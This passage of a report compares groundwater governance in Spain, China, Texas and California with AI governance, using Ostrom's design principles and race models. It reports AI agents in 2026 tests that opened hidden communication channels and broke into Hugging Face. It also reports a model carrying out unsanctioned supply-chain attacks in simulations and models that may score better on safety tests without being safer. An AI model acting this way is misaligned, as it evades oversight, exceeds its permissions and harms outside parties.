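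Governments often respond by raising the penalties. Jordan introduced prison terms of one to three years for people who broke its well-licensing rules. But farmers don't expect a penalty to be enforced if enforcing it would cause an uproar. Farmers in the Western Mancha had learned that a €30,000 fine for an illegal well would be cut to €1,800. Harsher penalties also let dishonest officials demand bigger bribes. In a 2004 survey that Molle and Closas cite in discussing India, more than 40% of respondents had bribed water officials to alter their meter readings. In 1974, a chief minister of Gujarat refused to sign a groundwater law, seeing no way to enforce it on a million small wells without creating new opportunities for bribery.

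Meters can reduce the need for inspectors, but farmers break or tamper with them. Tunisia never made them compulsory on its tubewells because officials expected tampering and could not have dealt with it. The problem is partly technical, and newer equipment reduces it. Some places now use prepaid cards that switch off a pump when its quota runs out, meters that report remotely, or satellite images that reveal new wells, but someone still has to act on the information.

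The people who would have to act often have reasons not to. Politicians fear losing farmers' votes, and some pump groundwater themselves. On the day Yemen banned new wells in the Sana'a Basin, the interior minister was reportedly drilling an illegal one on his own land. Ministries also work against each other. Morocco's water agencies try to limit pumping, while its agricultural plan subsidizes wells and drip irrigation.

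Even ignorance about the aquifer is partly political. In the Altar-Pitiquito area of Mexico, farmers pumped about 308 million cubic meters a year. Experts in the 1970s put the aquifer's total refill at about 300 million, so pumping looked almost balanced. Later estimates were 213 million, 118 million and 70 million. Aquifers are hard to measure, but honest mistakes should be too low as well as too high. Molle and Closas found that official estimates almost always start too high and come down later. They suspect that authorities prefer optimistic figures because realistic ones would force them to cut someone's water.

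Molle and Closas concentrated on the hardest cases, places with heavy overpumping and a lot of farming, and did not mean their review to represent all countries. A government that kept its aquifers healthy from the start would be less likely to appear in it.

### Where governments did cut pumping

Molle and Closas also looked for successes. Japan stabilized some of its coastal aquifers with well rules so strict that pumping became uneconomical. In Koto Ward, Tokyo, wells drilled after 1962 had to be more than 650 meters deep, with outlets smaller than 21 square centimeters. But the users were mainly factories and utilities, and the government gave them subsidized surface water instead. In Denmark, where water use has halved in 25 years, about 2,500 companies do most of the pumping for public supply, and officials can check the companies' reports against their billing.

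A determined government can go far in restricting pumping, as China did in Minqin County. Some 32,000 people had left the county by the early 2000s as the wells failed, and Beijing feared that its oases would dry up and two deserts would merge, sending sandstorms toward the capital. A $641 million plan from 2007 aimed to cut pumping from 517 million cubic meters a year to 89 million by 2010. Officials set quotas with prepaid cards, and by 2012 they had reportedly closed 3,000 of 7,000 wells, although some of those were already out of use. They had unusual advantages, since the land was public, the state had paid for the wells, and it compensated the farm groups that lost them. One expert told Molle and Closas that quotas were very poorly enforced elsewhere in China.

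The Edwards Aquifer in Texas is a better test of regulation alone, because its authority relied more on limiting demand than on finding new supplies. An environmental lawsuit led to this approach. State law then capped withdrawals at 450,000 acre-feet a year, but after many legal challenges the authority had issued permits for 549,000, and Texas did not provide the money to buy back the excess. In 2007 the legislature raised the cap to 572,000 acre-feet and added automatic cuts of 20% to 44% during droughts. The limit is therefore loose in wet years and strict when springs are at risk. Molle and Closas judge that the system appears to work despite little involvement by users, which fits poorly with Ostrom's principle that people should help make the rules they live under.

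Every success except Minqin had few users, little farming, a new source of water or a strong legal framework, so these cases offer little hope to a poor farming region with a hundred thousand small wells.

### Two halves of California

Southern California has some of the best-known examples of local control. Ostrom studied its groundwater basins for a doctorate in the 1960s, and in *Dividing the Waters* (1992) the political scientist William Blomquist credited the region with regulating them successfully. In basins such as Raymond and West Coast, pumpers went to court, negotiated cuts and had the court make the agreement binding. Orange County instead has a water district that requires meters on all but the smallest wells and publishes how much the major users pump each year, so that they can check on one another.

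Farther north, the San Joaquin Valley also had more than a hundred local bodies, according to Hamilton, an environmental historian at the University of Bergen. Most were organized around property lines or surface water, and none covered a whole aquifer. Beryl Crowe had warned that an industry would capture its regulator. Here the largest farms also gained control of the local bodies, and they kept pumping limits off the state legislature's agenda. They could afford to drill deeper when the water fell, while their neighbors' wells ran dry. By the 1970s water levels in many places had dropped by hundreds of feet, and the ground was sinking by as much as a foot a year.

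Both regions received large amounts of water from elsewhere, which makes the comparison more useful. Imports to the West Coast Basin were four or five times the groundwater used there, and the Colorado River now provides 60% of the supply in the Raymond Basin. Because pumping was capped, cities used the imported water in place of groundwater. The San Joaquin Valley had no cap, and Hamilton found that the imported water went largely to newly irrigated land and to permanent crops that needed more water, while pumping kept rising. Economists have looked for the same rebound in Kansas, on a much smaller scale.

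Southern California and the San Joaquin Valley differed in who pumped the water as well as in their rules. Southern California's main pumpers were a small number of cities and water agencies. The Raymond Basin had 30 in 1944 and has 16 today. A city also can't double its water use the way a farm can by planting a new orchard. The same rules would probably have helped the San Joaquin Valley, but getting its farmers to agree to them would have been much harder.

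Whether southern California counts as local control is also debatable. Molle and Closas list it among their cases of successful state control, because courts divided up the water and the state supervises the shares, but they acknowledge in a note that it arguably does not belong there. Users made the agreement and public authorities enforced it, much as in Sheridan 6. A court also imposed the Mojave cap that made a water market possible.

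*How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action* (2018) examined California's 445 groundwater basins and found that users could pump without restriction in 309 of them.

### California's 2014 groundwater law

In 2014 California passed the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act, becoming the last western state to regulate groundwater comprehensively. Under the law, local agencies must first form, write a plan for their basin and carry it out. The state's Department of Water Resources reviews the plan. If the plan is inadequate, the State Water Resources Control Board can put the basin on probation after a hearing. Most pumpers then have to report their pumping to the state and pay fees. The board says it must wait at least another year and hold another hearing before it can impose its own interim plan, limit pumping or fine people for exceeding their allotments.

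The threat directly addresses the fragmentation Hamilton describes. In the Delta-Mendota basin, the plans of 23 local agencies were inconsistent in key areas. According to the State Water Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin exits state intervention, returns to DWR oversight*, the department referred the basin for intervention in 2023, the agencies aligned their plans in 2024, and the board is no longer considering probation.

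Agencies in more than 90 basins had submitted plans by 2022, and the department referred seven of those basins to the State Water Board, according to the board's *Kern County Subbasin avoids probation under SGMA and returns to DWR oversight*. The board's *Water Board LegCon SGMA Update* (2026) shows that only three of the seven were still subject to intervention by May 2026. Tulare Lake and Tule had been on probation since 2024, and the board was considering probation for Pleasant Valley. The other four, Delta-Mendota, Kern County, Kaweah and Chowchilla, had returned to ordinary oversight without ever being on probation.

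Those last two basins show how slowly the backstop works when people resist. In April 2024, Tulare Lake became the first basin put on probation. A court suspended the process, which resumed only after an appeals court reversed the suspension. In August 2026, the lawsuit was still under way and an order still blocked enforcement in two local agencies' areas, according to the State Water Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates* (2026). In Tule, local agencies asked the board for exceptions from the reporting and fees due in May 2026, but the board refused, according to the law firm Baker Manock (2026). Across the two basins, however, the board has excused about 3,000 pumpers whose impact is minimal.

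The May 2026 list showed no basin under an interim plan, so the state had apparently not yet used its strongest power, which is to limit pumping. The threat of limits was enough to get better plans in four basins, but the number of approved plans doesn't show whether the threat reduces pumping. The law gives basins until the early 2040s to reach a sustainable balance, so local agencies can still promise cuts that future farmers will have to make.

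### Testing Ostrom's principles

California's law adds a layer above its local agencies, which fits Ostrom's eighth principle that small governing bodies should nest inside larger ones. This principle is the closest to polycentric governance, although nested bodies can also form a simple chain of command. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked all eight of Ostrom's principles against 91 studies of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems.

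Their main test used 77 cases from the more detailed studies. For each one they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term, and whether each principle was present. They left a blank where the original author was unclear. They also split three of the principles in two, which gave 11 separate tests. These are six of them:

| Principle | Present among successes | Present among failures | Probability of so strong a link by chance | Strength of link (0 to 1) |
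|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | under 0.0001 | 0.79 |
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | under 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 0.001 | 0.47 |
| Penalties start small | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 0.019 | 0.40 |
| Government accepts users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.032 | 0.31 |
| Small bodies nest inside larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.065 | 0.26 |

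Every principle was more common among the successes. Nesting was the only one that missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though it passed at 10%. That difference comes down to one case. If one more of the successful communities had been nested, the numbers would be identical to those in the row above.

In the last column, nesting has the weakest link to success of all 11 features, mainly because most of the failures had it too. Monitors who answered to users were common among the successes and almost absent among the failures. A community with outside layers of government above it but nobody monitoring the water would seem to have poor prospects.

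This kind of coding can show that a feature and success tend to occur together across very different places, but not which came first. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in trouble. Similarly, a thriving community may find it easier to hold elections or join a federation. Because so many entries were blank, Cox and colleagues also tested each principle separately, so they could not tell whether any one principle still mattered once the others were in place. Where they read a case differently from its author, they followed the author, so any bias toward what the author wanted to find carried over into their results.

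All 77 cases involved communities managing a shared resource. The study therefore helps to distinguish good community management from bad, but it can't show whether a community would do better than a government.

### What shared control adds

Rouillard, Babbitt and Pulido Velazquez, in *Transitioning out of Open Access*, find that the long debate between state and community control is still unsettled. Governments seem more accountable but have usually failed to reduce pumping to a sustainable level. Community control seems more legitimate, at least to the people it regulates.

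Co-management tries to give water users and the government the tasks each does best. Users know who is pumping and have a reason to care. In Ica, Peru, a farmers' representative reported a company that had drilled in a banned area, and the national agency fined the company almost $130,000 and closed its ten wells. The farmers could hardly have closed a large company's wells on their own, and the agency might never have found the wells without them. A government can also regulate users who refuse to join an agreement, and it can defend the agreement in court. Texas groundwater districts often lack the money for a court case. Molle and Closas found that a district facing a lawsuit either risks bankruptcy or grants the permit.

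The evidence that this combination works is thin. Molle and Closas (2020), in *Comanagement of groundwater*, looked at twelve cases and found varied results. Success was more likely with a credible environmental or legal threat, joint monitoring by users and officials, plenty of money and the right sort of user community. Twelve cases are few for testing four conditions, and Molle and Closas chose them as illustrations, so the sample can't show how often co-management succeeds. In an encyclopedia article on groundwater governance, they write that community, state and market arrangements have all tended to perform poorly. They see some potential in co-management, but say it has so far been limited to particular physical and political settings.

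One reason may be that agreement is expensive. *The Economics of Groundwater Governance Institutions Across the Globe* (Edwards and Guilfoos, 2020) compares ten aquifer systems on six continents and finds that many were still, in practice, open access. It explains this by comparing what users gain from restraint with what it costs to negotiate, monitor and enforce it. In the earlier example, each of the four farmers would be $60 better off if nobody pumped extra, but if meetings, meters and lawyers cost each of them $70, they would be better off continuing to overpump. With forty thousand farmers, the costs could be far higher, although the damage from overpumping might be too.

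The users who cut back also have to share in the gain. Near Monterey, California, pumping drew seawater into the aquifer and threatened wells by the coast. Coastal users wanted everyone to pump less, but inland farms, unaffected by the salt, refused. A limit might have benefited the area as a whole but left those farms worse off. Edwards and Guilfoos therefore see the best chances in local problems, where a few neighbors cause and suffer most of the damage. When the damage spreads across a whole basin, somebody has to compensate the losers or overrule them, and local users can rarely do either without a government.

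## Which lessons from wells and canals carry over to AI?

The studies of wells and canals offer a good method for comparing rules and strong evidence that limits need measurement and enforcement. They are much weaker evidence that AI developers could govern themselves. Irrigators in Nepal and Kansas were managing water their own harvests depended on, but many risks from AI fall on people who neither build it nor profit from it.

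### What people use up when they share knowledge

The theory seems harder to apply to AI than to wells and canals, because a million people can copy the same dataset and each have all of it. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003), by the library director Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, addresses this problem by separating ideas, which nobody uses up, from the artifacts that hold them, such as books and computer files, and the facilities that store the artifacts, such as libraries and the internet. A facility has limited room and decays unless someone pays to maintain it. This makes a library a common-pool resource, even though the theorems people read about there are public goods.

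Maintaining a dataset raises the farmers' dilemma again. Everyone who uses the dataset gains when someone corrects its errors, so each user would rather leave the work to others. Hess and Ostrom point out that the same temptation returns when a group tries to solve the problem, because rules, monitoring and penalties benefit every user, including those who did nothing to provide them. The older theory of the commons implied that people could never solve the original problem, because they would first have to solve two more, making rules and enforcing them. Field studies showed that many groups manage to solve all three.

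The supply of new training data can shrink even though copying doesn't use up what already exists. *Governing the large language model commons* (Makridis and Ammons, 2025) argues that AI companies keep drawing on articles and other creative work while the reward for producing it falls. If readers ask a model instead of visiting a newspaper's website, as lawsuits against AI companies allege, the newspaper loses advertising revenue. It may then publish less, leaving less for people to read and for companies to train models on.

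Too much restriction can also do damage. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), Hess and Ostrom describe a worry that excessive patenting in biomedical research will lead scientists to use too little of what others have found. The eight design principles came from small, homogeneous systems, and Hess and Ostrom left it to further research to determine whether the principles apply to anything as large and complex as knowledge.

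### Five layers and eight principles

Garrido-Merchán applies the principles to AI as a whole. In this account, an AI commons exists when a defined community decides, under rules it made itself, who may use a shared resource, who contributes and who benefits. The resources fall into five layers.

| Layer | What can run short | Example of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labor to clean, document and license it | Common Voice, a collection of speech recorded by volunteers |
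| Compute | Chip time | EuroHPC, a pool of publicly owned European supercomputers |
| Models | Information about how developers built them | BLOOM, a language model that an open group of researchers built on a public supercomputer |
| Knowledge and evaluation | Maintenance of tests and software | Open-source software libraries |
| Energy | Electricity, and water for cooling | Cooperatives whose members share surplus power |

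Garrido-Merchán rates, on a four-point scale, how far existing institutions have developed each of the eight principles at each of the five layers. Data scores highest overall, because trusts and cooperatives already give people clear membership, legal standing and some say over the rules. Monitoring is strong for compute, which is easy to measure, and for models, where developers have standard ways to document their work.

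Energy is among the weakest areas, although data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Graduated penalties are another weak area. Hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their patients' records if each sends in only the changes its data makes to the model. If one hospital sends corrupted changes, the others can expel it, but they usually have no milder penalty. Users also lack a say in the big public computing pools. For example, under the plan for a US national pool, administrators decide who gets time on the machines.

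Garrido-Merchán concludes that sharing only one layer is fragile, since a group that governs its data well may still depend on a company's chips. Durable arrangements, Garrido-Merchán argues, combine several layers, as BLOOM did with public computing, open weights and published documentation. But the ratings are one researcher's judgment, which Garrido-Merchán calls "a map, not a measurement". BLOOM dates from 2022, and few AI arrangements are old enough for the kind of long-term test that Cox and colleagues applied to Ostrom's principles, so the claim that combining layers makes them last is still a prediction.

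The case for treating every layer as a commons is also stronger for some layers than others. Chip time and electricity fit the definition of a common-pool resource well once people share them. For model weights, Garrido-Merchán relies on the developer's power to choose how to release them. That power lets the developer keep people out, but it doesn't mean that one person's use leaves less for others. Limits on use can prevent a shortage of chip time, but released weights never run short, so any limit on them needs a different reason.

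### Five differences between water and AI

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) limited her study to scarce, renewable resources, each within a single country and with 50 to 15,000 users who depended on it heavily for their income. She chose these cases as a biologist chooses a simple organism, because the process she was studying is easier to see in them. AI development falls outside most of these limits. Whether that matters depends on how each limit contributed to her results.

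An aquifer exists before anyone drills, whereas AI companies create the models that others might want a say in. Canals are a closer comparison than wells because farmers had to build and repair them. But head-end farmers in Nepal needed their neighbors' labor, while a large developer can build a model without help from the people who want a say in governing it. Strict rules could also lead a company to build less, but a pumping limit doesn't reduce the rainfall that refills an aquifer.

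The small number of leading AI developers should make agreement easier, since most successful cases of groundwater regulation also had few users. But a few powerful users can block a change that would benefit everyone else. Ostrom lists this among the reasons groups fail, and it happened in California's San Joaquin Valley. In AI, a university that rents chips from a large AI company has little bargaining power.

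Fishers and irrigators often had years to work out their rules. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, experimented with maps and rotations for a decade before they found a fair way to share the fishing sites. The irrigators of Sheridan 6 spent about three years on their plan. AI systems can change substantially in a few months, and Ostrom warned that rapid change from outside can leave a group too little time to adjust. A rule that refers to what current models can do may be out of date before everyone has agreed to it.

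Ostrom's first principle calls for a clear boundary, but AI companies and their users are spread across the world. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that this matters less than it seems, because local and global problems have the same logic. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examined global resources and the risks of emerging technologies, and found that Ostrom's principles hold up well but need some changes. However, no court can make an agreement binding on both American and Chinese AI developers, as one could for Southern California's water users.

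Finally, some mistakes with AI may be impossible to undo. If a canal rotation leaves the tail-end fields dry, farmers can change it the next season. Water users can do permanent damage too, as they did in the San Joaquin Valley, but the ground there sank visibly over decades. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a disaster might come without smaller accidents to learn from. That risk weakens the case for Ostrom's small first penalties, which make sense when the first offense does little harm.

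### When cooperation harms outsiders

Ostrom also excluded cases in which the users of a resource could do major harm to outsiders, and for AI this is the most serious omission. The users she studied could badly harm one another, but she left out factories that pollute other people's air and groups of sellers large enough to control a price. In the remaining cases, a group that preserved its resource usually did no great harm to the public, but we can't safely assume the same of AI developers.

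An example with invented numbers shows why. Four developers are each considering a risky release that would earn its maker $100. Each release would reduce trust in all four developers' products, costing each developer $15, or $60 in total. It would also do $200 of harm to outsiders, net of any benefit they get from the product.

| Who decides | Harm they take into account | Gain or loss from one release | Decision |
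|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | $15 | +$85 | Release |
| All four developers together | $60 | +$40 | Release |
| Everyone affected | $260 | −$160 | Hold back |

The releases would still go ahead even if the developers solved their own commons problem perfectly. More generally, suppose a release earns its maker *b* and does damage *m* to a group of *n* developers and *x* to outsiders. Self-government can prevent harmful releases when *b* is between *m*/*n* and *m*. When *b* is between *m* and *m* + *x*, the group gains from a release that leaves society worse off.

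Cooperation can make matters worse. If four developers each spend $10 on safety tests because their customers would otherwise go to a rival, they can save $40 by all agreeing to stop. They could run this agreement by Ostrom's principles, with clear membership, a vote for each company, monitoring, and small fines for anyone who keeps testing. Hess and Ostrom accept the general point, writing that a commons "is not value laden" and may have good or bad results.

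Groups of AI systems raise the same problem. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorized way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. The agents cooperated impressively with one another, but about 700 of them also took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

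Rules that make agents cooperate better would not necessarily have prevented this. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes using Ostrom's principles to keep AI agents inside a firm working toward the firm's goals. Harré models how such rules spread with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation divides the change in average performance into competition between groups and competition within them. Competition between groups often favors cooperation, but neither part includes harm to people outside all the groups. Harré also discusses institutions that enrich an elite, but that concern comes from a different body of work.

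### How far outside oversight helps

Ostrom's principle of nesting suggests a possible answer. Makridis and Ammons would leave most decisions to local groups and have a higher authority step in for major harm to others or violations of rights. Törnberg argues that humans must keep authority over what AI agents are for, and that whoever holds this authority must answer to the people affected. Similarly, at the Edwards Aquifer in Texas, an environmental lawsuit led to limits that the pumpers had not written.

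The example of the four developers shows what such oversight can add. Suppose a court makes each developer pay for part of the harm that its own release does to outsiders. A developer deciding alone would cancel its release only if the payment were above $85. If the four could make binding agreements, they would cancel their releases at any payment above $40, because they would also count the damage to one another. So for payments between $40 and $85, liability and self-government together prevent a release that neither would prevent alone.

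This is a good argument for having both, but it depends on a court that can identify the harm and a developer that can pay for it. No company could pay for a large enough disaster, and compensation would not reverse it. A well-organized industry may also be better at persuading legislators to keep the payment below $40, which is close to what Beryl Crowe feared about regulators.

Outside authorities can also stop agreements that would have helped. In the 1950s, fishing unions on US coasts tried to limit who could fish and how much they caught. According to Hess and Ostrom, the Justice Department successfully prosecuted them for breaking antitrust law, even though international competition left them little power over prices. Partly as a result, many inshore fisheries stayed open to all for much of the century. An agreement among AI companies to delay risky releases could likewise be hard to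 distinguish from one to limit competition.

Adding layers of governance does not by itself give outsiders a voice. In the nested system that Garrido-Merchán proposes, contributors belong to projects, projects belong to foundations or cooperatives, and these belong to a wider network of standards and public infrastructure. Someone who is harmed by an AI system but contributed nothing to it has no obvious place in this structure. The field studies can't show whether nesting would protect such people, because they measured success by how the community's own resource fared.

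### What carries over

The water studies are most useful to AI as a model for research. Törnberg proposes a cleaner test than the edge of the Mojave water market allowed: give similar groups of AI agents the same tasks and resources but different rules. One group of research agents might have to review other agents' papers before submitting its own, while reviewing is optional for another group. Researchers could assign the rules at random, which would avoid the doubt that remains about Sheridan 6, where the irrigators chose their own limit.

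Törnberg would measure what the agents achieve separately from whether they stay within the limits people set, since a rule could improve one and worsen the other. This is still a proposal, and the results would apply more directly to AI agents than to the companies that make them.

| Lesson | Example from water | Use in AI | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare rules while keeping the technology the same | Farms on both sides of the Mojave boundary | Run the same AI agents under different rules | Nobody can copy a company or a government |
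| Measure use before limiting it | Meters on the wells in Sheridan 6 | Record chip time and electricity use | The amount of computing is a poor guide to how dangerous it is |
| Make enforcement credible | Spanish farmers knew that heavy fines would be cut | Choose penalties that officials will really impose | A penalty may come too late |

Several other features of the water cases do not transfer:

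- **A natural limit.** Hydrologists can estimate how much pumping would keep an aquifer level, but no similar figure exists for how much AI risk a society can bear.
- **Slow learning by trial and error.** It needs stable conditions and mistakes that people can survive and correct.
- **Small penalties for first offenses.** They are unsuitable where one violation could do enormous harm.
- **The record of successful self-government.** It comes mostly from people who would suffer if their own resource failed, and it says little about groups that can pass the damage on to others.

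## How can one tell a governance failure from a technical gap in AI?

One way to tell is to ask whether better tools or better rules would solve the problem. If developers would ignore even a perfect safety tool, the main problem is governance. If they would follow the best rules anyone could write and still not know how to make a system safe, the gap is mainly technical, and stricter enforcement would not help much. Many AI risks are partly governance failures and partly technical gaps.

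The four tests below are this report's own, derived from the water studies. They have no track record in AI, so they are better for organizing evidence than for settling an argument.

1. Adoption: if a perfect, free safety tool existed, would those who need it use it?
2. Idle remedy: does a working measure already exist unused, and why?
3. Rebound: would users spend the safety gain on more risk?
4. Compliance: if everyone obeyed the best rules, would they know how to comply?

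### What the answers mean

The adoption test comes from the example of the four farmers, who had no reason to pump less even with a perfect groundwater sensor. In AI, whether anyone would adopt a technical tool to prevent harm depends on who causes the harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable and what they intended. A developer whose product turns out worse than expected would presumably welcome the tool. One who knowingly accepts harm for profit might use it only if it didn't slow them down or reduce sales, and a criminal building a weapon would not want it.

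Some harm results from the combined actions of many parties rather than from any one of them. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. A tool that made each program do exactly what its owner wanted might not have prevented the crash.

An unused remedy points to a governance failure only once it is clear why no one uses it. It may be too expensive for whoever has to pay, the people who want it may lack authority, or it may not work as well as they think. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released one of its Claude models without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. This looks like an unused remedy,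 but UK AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests at the time, so the reason could lie with either Anthropic or the institute. The pause did not stop all testing, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute tested that OpenAI model in simulations before its release.

The rebound test comes from the dispute over irrigation nozzles in Kansas. A "yes" means that a safety tool needs a limit alongside it.

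The compliance test is whether the harm would stop if everyone obeyed the rules. It comes from aquifers that nobody could measure properly. In Altar-Pitiquito, Mexico, early estimates of the refill were too high, so farmers who obeyed a limit based on them could have kept draining the aquifer. If obeying the rules would not stop the harm, the problem is a technical gap.

People who answer these questions often have a stake in the answer. A company may prefer to say its problem needs more research, since that postpones any duty to act. A campaigner for a new law may exaggerate how well existing measures work.

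### When a safety tool leads to more accidents

Suppose companies deploy an AI system in ten places, each with a 2% risk of a serious accident, so they can expect 0.2 accidents. Then someone invents a tool that halves the risk, and the companies feel safe enough to deploy the system in thirty places, which raises the expected number of accidents to 0.3.

| | Deployments | Risk in each | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one |
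|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| With the tool, use triples | 30 | 1% | 0.3 | 26% |
| With the tool, use capped | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |

The last column assumes that accidents are independent. If *n* deployments each carry a risk *p*, the expected number of accidents is *n* × *p*. A safety tool raises this number only if the number of deployments grows by a larger factor than the risk falls. Here the tool halves the risk, so the break-even point is twenty deployments. If people also start using the system for more dangerous work, the damage per accident grows and the break-even point comes at fewer deployments.

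More accidents do not necessarily leave society worse off, since the twenty extra deployments may do a great deal of good. The problem is when the companies get the benefits and other people are harmed by the accidents.

Competition gives developers another reason to use up a safety gain. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

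Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.25. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the rival can win only by going below 0.6, which would earn it slightly less than 0.6 on average. Accepting defeat earns it 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, so it has no reason to cut corners. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.8, the rival would undercut it and win, so the leader stays at 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%.

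The 2016 model doesn't include a safety tool, but one that halves the risk at every safety level is easy to add. If nobody changed their safety level, the risk would then be 10%. But the rival could lower its safety level to just below 0.6 and win with a risk of only about 20%. Winning this way is worth about 0.8 to the rival and losing is worth about 0.68 (0.75 × 0.9), so it takes fewer precautions. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.2, where the rival can't get ahead even with no precautions.

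| | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.8 | 20% |
| Tool, and a rule that holds both teams to at least 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Tool, no rule | 0.2 | 40% |

With these numbers, the tool doubles the danger of the result even though it halves the danger of every choice. If *e* is 0.5 instead, the risk starts at 60% and the tool lowers it to 40%, because the teams had less caution to give up.

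Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger of an AI race. Information can also increase it, since a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to hurry. Openness alone may therefore not calm a race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, 2022) studies races between states for risky technologies. A rule like the one in the table is hardest to get between states, since no higher authority can hold both sides to it. These models depend on a trade-off between speed and safety. If customers prefer safer systems, or if safety research also makes systems more useful, a developer has less reason to cut corners.

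There is little direct evidence that AI developers behave this way. AI has no equivalent of the Kansas well records, so researchers can't compare how developers behaved before and after a safety improvement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes competitive pressure to deploy systems before testing them adequately, but that is not a measurement of how developers respond to safety improvements. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That fits the models' account of how a company reacts to a rival, but it isn't evidence that better safety tools make developers less careful.

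### Would alignment be enough?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) objects to treating alignment as a problem that people can solve once and for all. Großmann argues that even well-aligned systems could do serious harm together, because alignment is usually a property of one system, while much of the harm would come from many systems interacting with people and institutions.

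Public offices that accept comments and applications could face a governance failure without any technical gap. Writing a submission used to take time, which kept the numbers manageable. An AI agent that files an objection for its user is doing what it should, but a million agents doing the same could overwhelm the office. The time officials spend on one submission is not available for others, and aligning each agent more closely with its user would not give them more.

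Großmann also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models whose developer had trained them to follow a set of ethical principles. Organizations of several such models met business goals better than single models did, but performed worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that such studies do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They show that safety training may fail when models work together, which is a weaker claim than that perfect alignment would fail.

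Incentives are the other half of the case. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper, begins with Keynes's 1930 prediction of a 15-hour working week. Output per hour in the United States rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. Dasdan argues that competing firms turned the gain into more output.

Dasdan looks for five conditions:

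- There are several independent actors.
- Each has a yes-or-no choice that can harm the others.
- The harmful choice pays better whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if all held back.
- An agreement to hold back is hard to enforce.

The two payoff conditions are enough to guarantee a bad outcome if the actors meet only once. The four farmers who shared an aquifer were in this position, and Dasdan argues that AI developers are too, if their payoffs have this form. A computer has checked the proofs, but they establish only what follows from the payoffs. Dasdan also scores problems on a "Tragedy Index", where governing breakthroughs in AI scores worse than climate change or nuclear weapons. Dasdan calls the index heuristic, and its scores rest on judgment.

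Competitors have a reason to skimp on alignment if it makes their systems more expensive or delays them. If alignment adds no expense or delay, they will all adopt it, but each system will then serve its owner's aims, and the owners will still be competing.

The reply is that institutions can't do much without knowing what to require. Suppose a legislature with full authority, honest developers and plenty of inspectors passed a law against releasing any model that would attack outsiders. A developer who wanted to obey would have to find out whether its model would attack, and Großmann's own evidence suggests that this may be impossible to establish. Großmann cites a result that, in general, no finite number of observations can certify how a system will behave across an unlimited range of situations.

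That is a worst-case result, and a particular model may be easier to check. In another experiment that Großmann cites, models trained on descriptions of safety tests then refused harmful requests more often in such tests. A regulator who sees a better score therefore can't tell whether the model has become safer or only better at tests, and this practical difficulty is more pressing than the worst case. Texas judges faced a similar difficulty with groundwater in 1904.

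Verification also matters for voluntary agreements. Dasdan notes that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if the parties are patient and can detect and punish cheating. Developers who can't check one another's models have little basis for such an agreement, so a technical gap partly explains why it is hard to enforce.

Institutions can still regulate what they can see. In the deployment example, allowing ten deployments instead of thirty cuts expected accidents by two-thirds, whatever the risk in each deployment. But without knowing that risk, nobody can tell whether ten is cautious or reckless. Such indirect rules may be good enough where accidents are small and people can learn from them. For a system that could cause a catastrophe on its first failure, the cap might have to be zero, and only better verification could justify raising it.

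### The July 2026 cyber test

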